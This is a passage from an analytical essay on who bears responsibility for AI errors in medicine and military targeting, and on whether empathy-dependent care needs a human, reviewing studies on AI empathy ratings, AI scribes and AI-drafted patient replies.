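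These statements can all be true. Software can work as designed while using old information, and a person can approve a target without knowing the information is old. By late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings. It is still unclear whether the AI proposed or ranked the school as a target, what the person who approved the strike saw, and whether that person had any practical way to find the mistake.

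The pace of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, gives some reason for concern. Many teams worked at once, so this doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular target, but it does make it harder to believe, without evidence, that each one was checked carefully. Amodei's point about the final decision is about who had authority, not who was to blame. If the reports of ignored warnings are correct, whoever received the warnings and the commanders who set the pace share responsibility.

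### Malpractice and product liability

A patient harmed by a doctor who used AI can make two main kinds of claim. In a malpractice claim, the patient argues that the doctor or hospital was careless, so the focus is on the person with the final say. In a product liability claim, the patient argues that the maker sold defective software, for instance because the design was unsafe or the warnings were inadequate.

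American courts judge a doctor by what a reasonable physician would have done in similar circumstances. Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* says that existing cases apply this test whether or not the doctor used AI, and that no precedent assigns any responsibility to the system or its developer. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, written in 2020, described British and Irish courts as similarly unwilling to hold developers of medical AI liable. It also noted that almost a third of medical negligence claims in a British review named radiology as the specialty mainly at fault, so radiologists have more reason than most doctors to care who is held liable.

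Leaving final decisions to humans, which supporters of the arrangement value for safety, can also protect an AI tool's developer from liability. After a patient died in Alabama, the family's lawyers sued over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. According to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, the software developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left the final medical decisions to doctors.

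If calling a product an assistant reduces its developer's liability, the developer has a financial reason to use that label however people use the product. A program that almost nobody overrides can have the same licence wording as one that doctors check carefully. Courts would do better to consider whether the doctor could realistically check the output.

Courts may be moving in that direction. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the United States are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. "You can't just hold the end user responsible," Hilbert said. He was describing AI in general, and malpractice law may be slower to change, so his statement doesn't necessarily contradict Sermo's account.

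Proving a case against a developer is still difficult. Bettelheim notes that more than one company may have built the system, that nobody may be able to show where an opaque model went wrong, and that the damage may appear only long after a hospital starts using it. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* adds that federal law may block some claims altogether. The doctor is easy to identify and has malpractice insurance, which makes them an easier target for a patient's lawsuit even when the software was the main cause of the harm.

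### Contracts that move the bill

Hospitals and developers can also decide between themselves who pays by signing a contract with an indemnification clause, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses from a lawsuit. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and puts 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the hospital. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, the hospital pays the full $1 million. The patient still gets the money, but the developer avoids a $600,000 loss and so has less financial reason to fix its software.

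An indemnification clause can protect either the developer or the health care organisation. NSO, which insures nurses and other health professionals, advises health care organisations that they are in a buyer's market and should bargain for indemnification by the developer. It also advises them to check that the developer has adequate insurance and that disclaimers in the terms of use don't apply to their organisation. A large hospital chain may be able to get such terms, but a small clinic probably has to sign whatever the vendor offers.

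### The American Medical Association's framework

Doctors ranked a clear liability framework as their highest regulatory priority for AI in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey (HIT Consultant, 2026). The association published its own framework on 29 October, dividing responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and objecting to vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026).

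The central argument is that physicians control too little of how AI is built and used. They don't choose the data a model learns from, and often they don't choose the model or decide how it fits into the hospital's other systems. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises the association's view as being that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much is outside their control. Each party should answer for its own part. This is close to the principle, described earlier, that blame should depend on what each party could have known and changed. It also explains the objection to the contracts, since a clause that moves the developer's costs to someone else means that the party paying is not the one in control.

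Bettelheim reports that, two weeks later, the association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. It also wants laws that make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the association wants that organisation to be held responsible for the product's harmful errors.

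The proposals would change the result most when a doctor can't see the error. The older view, on which the clinician always answers, treats the following situations alike:

| What went wrong | If the clinician always answers | Under the association's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor uses a tool for something it wasn't meant for | The doctor | Probably still the doctor, since the protection covers only intended use |
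| A tool gives plausible advice based on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor can't check | The doctor | The developer or vendor |
| Triage software underrates a case without the doctor's knowledge | The doctor | The developer or vendor, and possibly the health system |
| A hospital requires a tool, and the tool causes a harmful error | The doctor | The hospital or vendor |

### Should the clinician always answer?

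The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, has put much more of the burden on physicians. Jesse Ehrenfeld, speaking for the American Medical Association, told Law360 that the federation's principles would make the physician solely liable for harm from AI tools. He wanted shared liability, with responsibility going to whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. The Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen was surprised by the emphasis on physicians and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly.

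The federation's view has some merit. Under it, patients know whom to sue, and the last person who could catch an error has a strong reason to look for it. Doctors themselves sometimes accept it. At a panel covered by Medical Economics, one speaker, Curtis, said that physicians who use AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes," but also wanted developers to tell them exactly what the tools can and can't do.

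Holding the radiologist solely liable gives the developer and the hospital too little reason to prevent errors that only they could prevent. If a program fails on images from one kind of scanner, the developer can discover that by testing it on thousands of scans. A radiologist may see only a few of the failures and have no way to recognise the pattern. Making the radiologist pay for all of them would make radiologists more cautious or deter some from using the program, but it would not correct the fault. The rule that the party best placed to prevent an error should pay for it works better here, and it would still hold the radiologist liable for missing a bleed that any careful reader would have seen.

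The association's position is awkward because it wants doctors to stay in charge, but a broad legal shield would remove part of the personal stake on which Parsons and Rodman base their defence of that role. Doctors would still have their professional pride, their conscience and the risk to their licence, but these may not reassure an injured patient.

A narrower shield would avoid most of the difficulty. It could protect doctors from liability for errors that no reasonable check would have revealed, while leaving them liable for failing to check. The phrase "as intended" does not quite make that distinction. Software companies write the instructions, and a developer could state that doctors must verify every output independently. Almost any error would then show that the doctor had not used the product as intended, and the doctor would lose the protection.

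The rule on required tools is the most convincing of the proposals. Doctors can normally be held responsible for relying on a program because they chose to use it, but a doctor whose employer requires the program has no such choice. The rule should also apply when the pressure is informal, as it was for the recruiting director whose team expected a reason for every disagreement with the software. Informal pressure would be harder to prove, but a hospital's records of how often its doctors override the program, and what happens to those who do, would be useful evidence.

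The groups involved tend to favour rules that place responsibility on others. Doctors want developers and health systems to take on more of it. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how the systems perform, arguing that a hospital can't easily find flaws in an opaque model. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, has asked the Food and Drug Administration to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Each group has a point about what it can't control, but a hospital that has bought a program can at least count the errors it makes on the hospital's own patients.

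Patients shouldn't have to wait for these organisations to settle the matter. A sensible arrangement would let the injured patient claim from the hospital, which chose the software and employed the doctor or allowed them to practise there. The hospital could then recover the developer's share, and the doctor would still owe the patient an explanation. A hospital can more easily afford experts to examine the model than a patient can, and it would have a strong reason to refuse contracts that prevent it from recovering money from the developer.

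## Whether work that depends on empathy needs a human

A doctor can give a correct diagnosis and still do the job badly, for instance by telling a woman that her cancer has come back and then leaving before she can ask a question. Breaking such news is an empathy-dependent task, meaning its success depends on the recipient being, or feeling, understood and cared about. Chen's care deficit reflects a common view that only people can do this work. The Topol Review, a 2019 plan for technology in Britain's health service, called empathy and compassion skills "that AI cannot replicate" (cited in Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2026, *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*). Yet *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) cites research in which a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support.

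Much of the disagreement is about the difference between being cared about and feeling cared about. A patient may feel cared about by software that cares about nobody, and may find a devoted doctor cold. Someone who says the work needs a human may be making a claim about what AI lacks, what patients experience, or what patients have a right to. Better software could refute only some of these claims.

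### Recognising, sharing and being moved to help

Psychologists commonly divide empathy into three abilities. Cognitive empathy is recognising what someone feels, emotional empathy is sharing the feeling, and motivational empathy is caring about the person and wanting to help. A nurse who checks on the woman after the doctor leaves may show all three by noticing that she is quiet because she is afraid, feeling some of that fear, and staying late to sit with her. But people can have some of these abilities without the others. A swindler may recognise a widow's loneliness and use it to rob her, and a surgeon may badly want to help a terrified patient without sharing the terror.

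Current AI has only the first ability, according to *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (2024). Whether that is enough to call it empathic depends on the definition. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026) points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which AI can plausibly do. People who object that AI can't feel are then holding it to a stricter standard than the one usually applied to doctors. But a patient who hears a hospital call its chatbot "empathic" will probably think the hospital means more than that.

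In *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024), Schaich Borg and Read leave aside what true empathy is and ask which abilities a particular task needs. They compare three medical uses:

| Use | Purpose | What the AI has to work out | Does it need feelings of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answerer | Answer medical questions online in a way that people will accept and act on | Roughly how the person feels | No |
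| Care assistant | Remind, reassure and guide people who are elderly, disabled or cognitively impaired | In more detail, what the person feels and believes, and sometimes what they can see and hear | No, though some users may like it to imitate them |
| Care provider | Give care in which the patient feels truly cared for, as in psychotherapy or the treatment of a long illness | Much the same as the care assistant | Yes, on the criteria that Schaich Borg and Read adopt |

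An AI that answers questions can do well by acknowledging that it is natural to be concerned. A care assistant that guides a confused man home needs to know more, such as whether he has noticed the traffic light, but it doesn't have to worry about him. In these two uses, the need for empathy is little reason to require a human, though safety may be a reason.

The "yes" in the last row is partly a matter of definition. Schaich Borg and Read define a care provider as one whose patients must feel truly cared for, and they take from other writers the view that this requires real feelings. They also stress that researchers don't yet have enough evidence to know which abilities are necessary in which setting. One conversation can also move between the uses. If the woman with cancer asks a chatbot at two in the morning what a blood result means, she may want an explanation of the number or she may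 want company.

### What AI lacks

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that empathic AI is impossible, unethical or both. By clinical empathy they mean imagining what a particular moment feels like to a particular patient, guided by one's own emotional response as the patient speaks. Their argument that AI cannot do this runs roughly as follows:

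1. People don't normally work out what others feel by inference. Someone with a headache doesn't conclude from their own wincing that they are in pain, and a nurse doesn't compare a patient's face with a memory of their own. The nurse's emotions respond to the patient's and guide what the nurse imagines.
2. AI has no such emotions, so it can only infer what a patient feels from data about the patient and about other cases.
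3. AI has no wish to help either, so if it picks out what matters to the patient, it does so by accident.
4. Therefore AI cannot empathise, and it cannot provide an equivalent that deserves the same reliance.

Montemayor and colleagues argue that empathy requires an emotional being who follows the patient's changing feelings and is motivated to help. They say that their argument doesn't depend on whether AI has conscious sensations, and they even allow that the person giving empathy may not need any special sensation. This lets them avoid a dispute that can't be resolved about what it is like to be a machine.

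But it also makes the third step easier to challenge. A system that repeatedly picks up on patients' fear is not right by accident, even if it has no wish to help. Their point is stronger when applied to changing circumstances. A nurse who cares about a patient has a reason to treat them well even in a situation nobody planned for. Software is shaped by its maker, who may want to help patients but may also want to keep them talking.

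*The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning*, which draws on Immanuel Kant, makes a more directly testable argument. It argues that empathy is a source of knowledge, because imagining another person's point of view shows us what matters to them, and that AI is likely to misread patients' interests because it has no first-hand experience of having interests. This could affect which diagnoses and treatments it considers and prioritizes. For example, it might recommend a drug that slightly numbs the fingers without grasping what that would mean to a pianist.

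The claim that work that depends on empathy needs a human is a prediction about performance, so it can be tested. Researchers could ask patients about their priorities and then see whether doctors or AI recommend treatments that fit those priorities better. Doctors have interests of their own, but they also misjudge what patients want, so it is far from obvious that they would do better.

### Whether good care needs empathy

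Some critics doubt that carers need empathy. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues that it often misleads people. He cites an experiment, which Hirmiz (2024) discusses in *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, about a girl with a fatal disease who was waiting for a treatment to ease her pain. Participants who first imagined how she felt tended to move her ahead of children who needed the treatment more, while the others tended to leave her where she was. Bloom also recalls that his uncle, who had cancer, got the most from doctors who stayed calm when he was anxious.

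Sally Dalton-Brown adds that care doesn't require shared experience. Palliative care workers look after the dying without having died, and doctors with severe autism may struggle with empathy but not with care.

Hirmiz, who like Chen wants AI to assist clinicians and not replace them, replies that these examples count only against too much empathy or empathy without judgment. A doctor can feel a patient's dread of needles and still give the tetanus injection. The uncle's doctors may have been calm because they understood what he needed. Carers can empathize with dying patients without having been through the same experience, because they know fear, pain and loneliness. Research Hirmiz cites suggests that people with autism often share others' feelings at least as well as anyone else but have more trouble inferring them. If so, Dalton-Brown's example shows that people can care for others despite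 weak cognitive empathy, the kind AI is best at.

Bloom's doubts about empathy also help the case for AI less than they seem to. He criticizes emotional empathy and recommends compassion instead, which he describes as a warm concern for others and a strong wish to help them. Software that doesn't share feelings would still need that concern to meet his standard, and present AI doesn't appear to have it.

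Hirmiz concedes that clinicians can provide some kinds of medical care well without empathy. In an episode of the television drama *Grey's Anatomy*, a Black surgeon operates on a man with a large swastika tattoo and saves his life, though she struggles to feel anything for him. Most patients who need surgery would accept it on those terms. Hirmiz still claims that patients' experience of care lacks something important if nobody who treats them has any empathy.

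### What patients get from empathy

Montemayor and colleagues describe three benefits of empathy in doctors. First, patients tell an empathic doctor more. Someone may say anxiously that "my headache just kept coming back" and explain why it frightens them only if the doctor seems to notice the worry. Second, patients follow advice more often when they trust the doctor, and that trust depends heavily on whether the doctor seems genuinely worried when there is reason to be. This matters a great deal because patients fail to follow about half of medical recommendations. Third, people with cancer cope better with the diagnosis if they sense that the doctor felt for them when they discussed it.

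All three benefits depend on what the patient perceives, so patients who perceived the same concern in software might well talk more freely, take their medicine and cope better. Defenders of the human carer therefore need a further argument, and Hirmiz offers a dilemma. If a hospital makes clear that the software feels nothing, patients will not feel cared for, but if it lets them believe otherwise, it deceives them.

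Hirmiz illustrates what is wrong with the deception using the philosopher Shelly Kagan's story of a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children wanted his possessions and his business partner was stealing from the firm. Few people would choose that life, however pleasant it felt, because they want to be loved, not just to believe that they are.

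The first half of the dilemma is a prediction, and *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to doubt it. People can be moved by a television character they know is fictional. They often reveal more to a virtual agent because they worry less about being judged, and in one experiment, confiding in a chatbot made people feel as good as confiding in a person. Bloom and his three co-authors on the paper had previously disagreed with one another about the value of empathy.

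Inzlicht and colleagues also argue that AI can express empathy in ways that people find hard to sustain. A nurse may have little empathy left for the eighth frightened patient of the night. People also find it easier to empathise with members of their own group than with strangers. When they tried ChatGPT, its expressions of empathy didn't decline over time or favour particular groups. These were informal tests of an early model, so they don't show that AI is free of bias, but software can answer at any hour.

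The same paper sets out serious risks. People who get used to unlimited sympathy may find their friends disappointing. A chatbot that sympathises with everything may encourage someone who wants to exploit a partner. The chatbot's maker may use a user's bond with it to influence them. And people may feel most cared for when someone has chosen to make an effort specifically for them. If this is right, the tirelessness that makes AI's empathy useful also makes it mean less to the person receiving it. A friend who gets out of bed to write to the woman with cancer makes an effort for her that a chatbot can't.

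### How AI's words compare with a clinician's

Howcroft and colleagues found 15 studies that compared AI's replies with those of health professionals, and pooled the 13 that had suitable data. ChatGPT's replies got higher ratings for empathy, with a standardised difference of 0.87 and a plausible range of 0.54 to 1.20. The researchers convert this into a 73% chance that a reply from ChatGPT would seem more empathic than one from a professional. For ratings that follow a bell curve, the formula is:

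P(AI rated higher) = Φ(0.87 / √2) ≈ 0.73

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The difference is roughly two points on a ten-point scale.

The raters were clinicians, students, members of the public and patients standing in for the original ones, and none of them had asked the question or received the answer as a patient. They judged only text, so professionals got no credit for tone of voice or body language. Professionals replied to their own patients, with access to their records, in only two of the studies. Many of the other replies came from public forums such as Reddit, where doctors answer strangers without pay.

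The size of the advantage also varied widely, and professionals came out ahead in two dermatology studies. The only study to use an established empathy questionnaire found a difference of just 0.15, though it was based on four common patient emails. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full replies beat the clinicians' replies, but its brief ones were not clearly better. Raters may therefore be partly rewarding length, and doctors who reply between appointments rarely have time to write at length.

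These results are good evidence that AI can write a message that reads as more empathic than a hurried clinician's. This matters because clinicians increasingly answer questions in writing. The studies appeared in 2023 and 2024, and newer models may do better.

AI's advantage also holds against people trained to comfort others. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht had 556 participants read about other people's experiences and compare possible responses. Participants rated AI's responses as more compassionate than those of crisis responders, even when they knew which responses AI had written.

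### What changes when people know the source

The result was different when the reply was about the participant's own life. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 people who described emotional situations of their own. AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive than the others did, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. Their ratings were lower if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

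The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. This fits the division of empathy into three abilities, since people can more easily accept that software has understood them than that it is sad for them. Festor and colleagues also report that participants in these studies would wait significantly longer for a human reply, even when they could have an AI reply at once.

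Festor and colleagues' own experiments, published in February 2026, found much weaker effects. Participants rated advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. People had written half of the texts and GPT-4 the other half, and the labels were sometimes false. The second experiment, with 500 participants, made the labels harder to miss:

| Rating out of 5 | Written by AI | Written by a person | Effect of an AI label |
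|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the friend's feelings | 4.17 | 3.50 | No significant effect |
| Seems motivated to engage with empathy | 4.28 | 3.93 | No significant effect |
| Seems to have felt something similar | No significant difference | No significant difference | Lower, 3.08 against 3.41 |
| Overall quality | 4.05 | 3.46 | Lower, 3.60 against 3.91 |

In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no significant effect on any of the four ratings. The result most likely differs from that of Rubin and colleagues because these participants were judging advice meant for somebody else. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that people in real need might react differently, and they suggest that people may have become used to AI. They also selected the texts that sounded most human, which may have weakened the effect of the label.

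*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which participants chose whether a person or AI would respond to them. They picked the person 57% to 62% of the time, according to *The AI empathy paradox*, a summary on Inzlicht's website. Yet when they chose AI, they rated its responses as better, as showing more effort and as making them feel more heard. These higher ratings may partly reflect who chose AI and when, since someone who picks it presumably thinks it might help.

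About 60% of choices went to a human and about 40% to AI, so a rule that everyone must have a human would override what many people want.

### Why ratings and labels don't settle the matter

A high rating shows that a message sounds caring, but caring for a patient also depends on what someone notices and does beyond that message. If the woman with cancer mentions that she has a scan on Thursday, a caring person might remember to phone on Friday, and might notice from her voice that she is worse than she admits. An observer who reads one reply can't judge any of this. A high rating also doesn't show that the patient slept better, disclosed a symptom or went back for treatment. Howcroft and colleagues describe the effect on patients' outcomes as uncertain.

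Ratings from recipients are more informative than ratings from observers, but even someone who feels cared for can be mistaken. In experiments by Rubin and colleagues, AI wrote every reply, yet participants who thought a person had written to them felt more supported than those who thought the reply came from AI. Like Kagan's businessman, the participants who felt more supported were comforted by a false belief, though only briefly.

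For the same reason, the effect of the label doesn't prove that empathy needs a human. It shows that people value the belief that another person has felt something for them, but that belief had its effect even when there was no such person. The ratings are consistent with two explanations. The effect could come from prejudice against machines, in which case it may fade as people get used to them. It could also be a sensible response to learning that nobody felt concern for them, just as a widow would think less of a moving letter if she learned that her friend's secretary had written it.

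Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human* notes that the exchanges in these experiments were also short. A single reply provides little evidence about months of therapy, in which a patient might grow attached to the software or tire of it. In a more useful trial, researchers would tell patients truthfully whether they were talking to a person or to software, follow them for months, and record whether they disclosed symptoms, kept to their treatment and coped. This would test the first half of Hirmiz's dilemma, but it would not show whether patients who did equally well with software had missed something they had a right to.

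### What patients have a right to

Philosophers who think something is missing when empathy doesn't come from a human often appeal to recognition, an idea they trace to Hegel. To recognise someone is to treat them as a person whose well-being and point of view count. Hirmiz adds that the person being recognised must also accept the other as a credible judge. People worry about whether their colleagues think they are lazy, but not about whether their phone does. Illness can make people doubt who they are, and for some patients the staff are almost the only people who can reassure them. Hirmiz cites Canadian figures from 2009 showing that one in five patients who were still in hospital while waiting for care elsewhere had been waiting for over a month.

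Hirmiz's version still depends partly on patients' attitudes. One of the conditions would be met if people came to accept AI as a credible judge, as some users of companion chatbots perhaps already do. Hirmiz doubts that most people ever will, because it will always be somewhat uncertain whether a machine has an inner life.

*The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that patients are entitled to expect mutual recognition from whoever treats them. It considers recognition more basic than empathy because honesty and respect for a patient's choices depend on it. A chatbot can only imitate the way people express recognition, which the article calls "an alienating absurdity". In Stuff (2024), a philosophy professor at Göttingen argues that giving a lonely or ill person software that simulates empathy treats them as an object, because it assumes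 that it doesn't matter whether anybody really listens.

Neither a better model nor a better trial would refute this argument, because it doesn't depend on how well the software writes or how satisfied the patient is. On this argument, a rushed, indifferent doctor is also a poor counterexample, because the doctor has failed to give the patient something the doctor could and should have given.

But the right is narrower than its defenders sometimes suggest. Few people expect recognition from a pill reminder. *Why care resists coding* (2026), which grounds care in mutual vulnerability, mainly objects to AI that replaces staff in dealing with patients. It accepts that AI can support clinicians who remain answerable for interpreting results and talking to patients.

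Patients can also choose not to exercise a right. Montemayor and colleagues accept that someone who knowingly uses AI as a "smart journal" to reflect on their feelings may benefit from it. They object to calling this empathy, because health services short of money might then offer it in place of staff, and patients might stop expecting anything better. That fear is reasonable, but it justifies honest labels and enough nurses, not denying the journal to people who want it.

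It also matters what the patient would otherwise have. A hospital that replaces the nurse at the woman's bedside with a chatbot takes away something she could reasonably expect. But if she is at home at two in the morning with nobody to call, a chatbot that is honestly presented as one doesn't deprive her of anything, because she would have no nurse without it either.

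## How empathy changes who does what

A cancer clinic that wants AI's help without losing human contact has to decide who does what. It could give AI the paperwork and leave the conversations to staff. It could have AI coach the staff or draft their words. Or it could let AI talk to patients about some things and bring in a person for the rest. Each option keeps a person involved, but patients get much more of that person's attention in some than in others.

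### AI does everything except the conversation

In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) propose that "AI treats the chart" while "humans treat the patient." This is a slogan for medical education, not a finding, but it matches what many clinicians want.

Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Efficiency and Empathy*, interviewed nine physicians and two nurses from American emergency departments about serious illness conversations. In these conversations, staff ask a patient whose life is in danger what matters most to them and whether they would accept treatments such as a breathing machine. Emergency staff may have only minutes to do this with someone they have never met. One physician described panicking at three in the morning with nobody to call for help.

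The staff wanted to hold the conversation themselves. They wanted AI to search the records for wishes the patient had already expressed, summarise the patient's story beforehand and draft the notes afterwards. Some would accept suggested questions on a screen, as long as they could ignore them. Others worried that a patient who noticed the screen would think the questions weren't "coming from the heart."

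Even the paperwork involves some understanding of the patient. One physician said the notes should record why a patient refused a treatment, because the next doctor will need to know the values behind the choice. A nurse feared that AI would record a passing mention of chest pain as a medical finding. Someone who was in the room therefore has to correct the AI's draft, which takes up some of the time saved.

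### Where the freed time goes

The time that AI saves may go to extra appointments instead of longer ones. One of the emergency physicians thought AI could save close to half of their working hours and imagined spending the saved time on "seeing more patients."

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, *JAMA*, April 2026) is the largest study of AI scribes so far. It covered 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems and compared changes among the 1,809 who got a scribe with changes among the rest. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, those with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on notes and 13 fewer minutes on electronic records overall. They saw about one extra patient every two weeks, and their work outside normal hours did not clearly fall.

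For a clinician with 24 hours of appointments a week, that saves about 40 minutes. If a visit takes half an hour, the extra visits would use about 15 of those minutes. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest clinicians may spend saved time on messages, test results and checking records, but they did not measure whether patients got longer conversations. Most of the clinicians who used a scribe had chosen to, so they may have differed from the others in ways the analysis missed. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* reports that a commentary published with the study raised the question of whether patients would be better off even if the savings grew.

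No hospital in the study made clinicians book more patients in return for a scribe. Neither did the University of California, San Francisco, where *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians with a scribe had 0.8 more visits a week. The university also supplied data to the larger study, so the two results are not fully independent. Still, they suggest that clinicians use some of the saved time for appointments even without an order from management.

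Great Ormond Street Hospital (GOSH, 2025) reports that, in a trial it led across nine health service sites in London, clinicians with an AI scribe spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, although appointments were 8.2% shorter. At the one emergency department that took part, they also saw 13.4% more patients per shift. St George's, in *Emergency department clinicians able to see more patients*, describes the 47 minutes saved per shift as equivalent to seeing one more patient. These figures come from the hospitals' own announcements, which give little detail about how they made the comparison.

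Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) had observers sit in on 169 consultations in Singapore for *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*. Clinicians looked at the patient for 77% of the visit with a scribe and 70% without one, a difference of roughly 50 seconds in an 11-minute visit. Visits took about as long either way. The study included only nine clinicians, all experienced users, and they chose which sessions to use the scribe in.

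AI scribes therefore probably give patients more of the clinician's attention during a visit, but there is much less reason to expect longer visits. Pressure to use the saved time for other things may also grow. *Policy brief*, an article on scribes and billing, describes how sellers now promote scribes as a way to raise revenue as well as to relieve tired doctors. A hospital that wants the saved time to go to difficult conversations should book longer appointments for them before the time goes to other uses.

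### AI coaches or drafts, and a person speaks

On TalkLife, an online platform for peer support, people write about their troubles and other users, mostly untrained, reply. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) built HAILEY, a writing assistant for these supporters, and describe it in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support*. If someone complained of growing stress at work and the supporter typed "Don't worry!", HAILEY might suggest replacing it with "It must be a real struggle!" The supporter could accept the suggestion with a click, rewrite it or ignore it.

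The researchers gave 300 TalkLife users a short lesson in empathy, then randomly assigned them to answer ten real posts each, either with or without HAILEY. When other TalkLife users compared the replies, they preferred those written with HAILEY 47% of the time and those written without it 37% of the time, and rated the rest as equal. On an automated measure of empathy from 0 to 6, replies written with HAILEY averaged 1.77, about 20% higher than the 1.48 average for those written without it.

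Supporters who said they found it hard to write replies gained about 39%, compared with 12% for the others. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because the researchers made the comparison after the trial and participants reported their difficulty only at the end. The trial, published in 2023, shows that AI can help people write more empathic messages. It doesn't show that the messages made anyone feel better, because the people who wrote the posts never saw the replies.

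About 65% of participants used HAILEY's suggestions directly, so we can't infer from the experiment how well they would write without it. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, tested coaching that ends before the person writes. Their 968 participants each had three short text conversations with an AI that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. Between conversations, some received personal feedback from an AI coach, some watched two short videos by a human coach, some got both and some got neither.

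The researchers counted how many people improved by more than measurement error could explain:

| Training between conversations | Share who reliably improved |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9% |
| Videos | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 21.6% |
| AI coach and videos | 26.3% |

Most people did not reliably improve even with the coach. The videos, about a minute and a half long in total, did almost as well as the coach at stopping people from giving unwanted advice. A language model scored the conversations, but human judges in a follow-up experiment tended to prefer the ones it had rated highly. Nobody tested whether the skill lasted or helped a real friend.

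Before any coaching, participants' self-reported empathy was unrelated to how empathically they wrote. Kumar and colleagues call this the "silent empathy effect". If many people care but convey it badly, AI can help them express their concern without having to supply any itself.

### Drafted replies to patients

Hospitals have adopted AI drafting mainly for replies to patients' written messages. The AI reads the message and the patient's record and drafts a reply, which a clinician edits and sends.

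The time savings have been disappointing. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia et al., 2024) found that clinicians at Stanford used the drafts for about a fifth of messages and spent no less time replying, although they reported less exhaustion. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) found that physicians at the University of California, San Diego, spent about a fifth more time reading and wrote longer replies. Both studies used older models, and better drafts may need less editing, but a doctor still has to read them.

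Some drafts contain dangerous mistakes. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (2024), Chen and colleagues had cancer doctors assess GPT-4's replies to invented patient messages. The doctors judged that about 7% of the replies could cause severe harm if nobody edited them, mostly because the replies were wrong about how urgent the problem was. A reply to a patient with a fever during chemotherapy is bad if it doesn't tell her to go to hospital, even if it is warm.

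Doctors don't catch all the errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox with 18 drafts, four of which contained planted errors. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. A doctor who does this may not have thought about the patient at all.

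Telling patients that AI wrote a reply seems to lower their satisfaction only slightly. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier et al., 2025) surveyed more than 1,400 patients of Duke University's health system. They slightly preferred replies that AI had written, but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI had written them. More than three quarters were satisfied either way. The messages were hypothetical, and people may mind more when the news is about their own health. But a small loss of satisfaction is a poor reason to hide the AI from patients, who may feel much more let down if they find out later.

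### Whose empathy does the recipient get?

People who send a greeting card with a printed verse don't pretend to have written it, but the card still carries their concern because they thought of the recipient and chose it. An AI draft can also carry the sender's concern if the sender has read the patient's message, agrees with the reply and would stand by it if the patient phoned. If the sender clicks "send" without reading, the reply doesn't express anyone's concern.

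The comparison with a greeting card fails when the recipient doesn't know that AI drafted the message. People know that a card's verse comes from the shop, but a patient will normally assume that a doctor who writes "I was so sorry to see your results" chose those words. AI may also draft false statements about the sender. One HAILEY user complained that the suggestions kept implying that the user had been through the same trouble as the person they were writing to. A supporter who hadn't would be lying if they accepted such a suggestion, even if they meant well.

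Coaching avoids most of this because the person chooses the words. It takes more effort, though, and a doctor with sixty messages to answer may prefer the draft. A clinic could reasonably use drafts for appointment times and routine results, and expect doctors to write the first sentences themselves when the news is bad.

### AI talks to the person, and a human takes over

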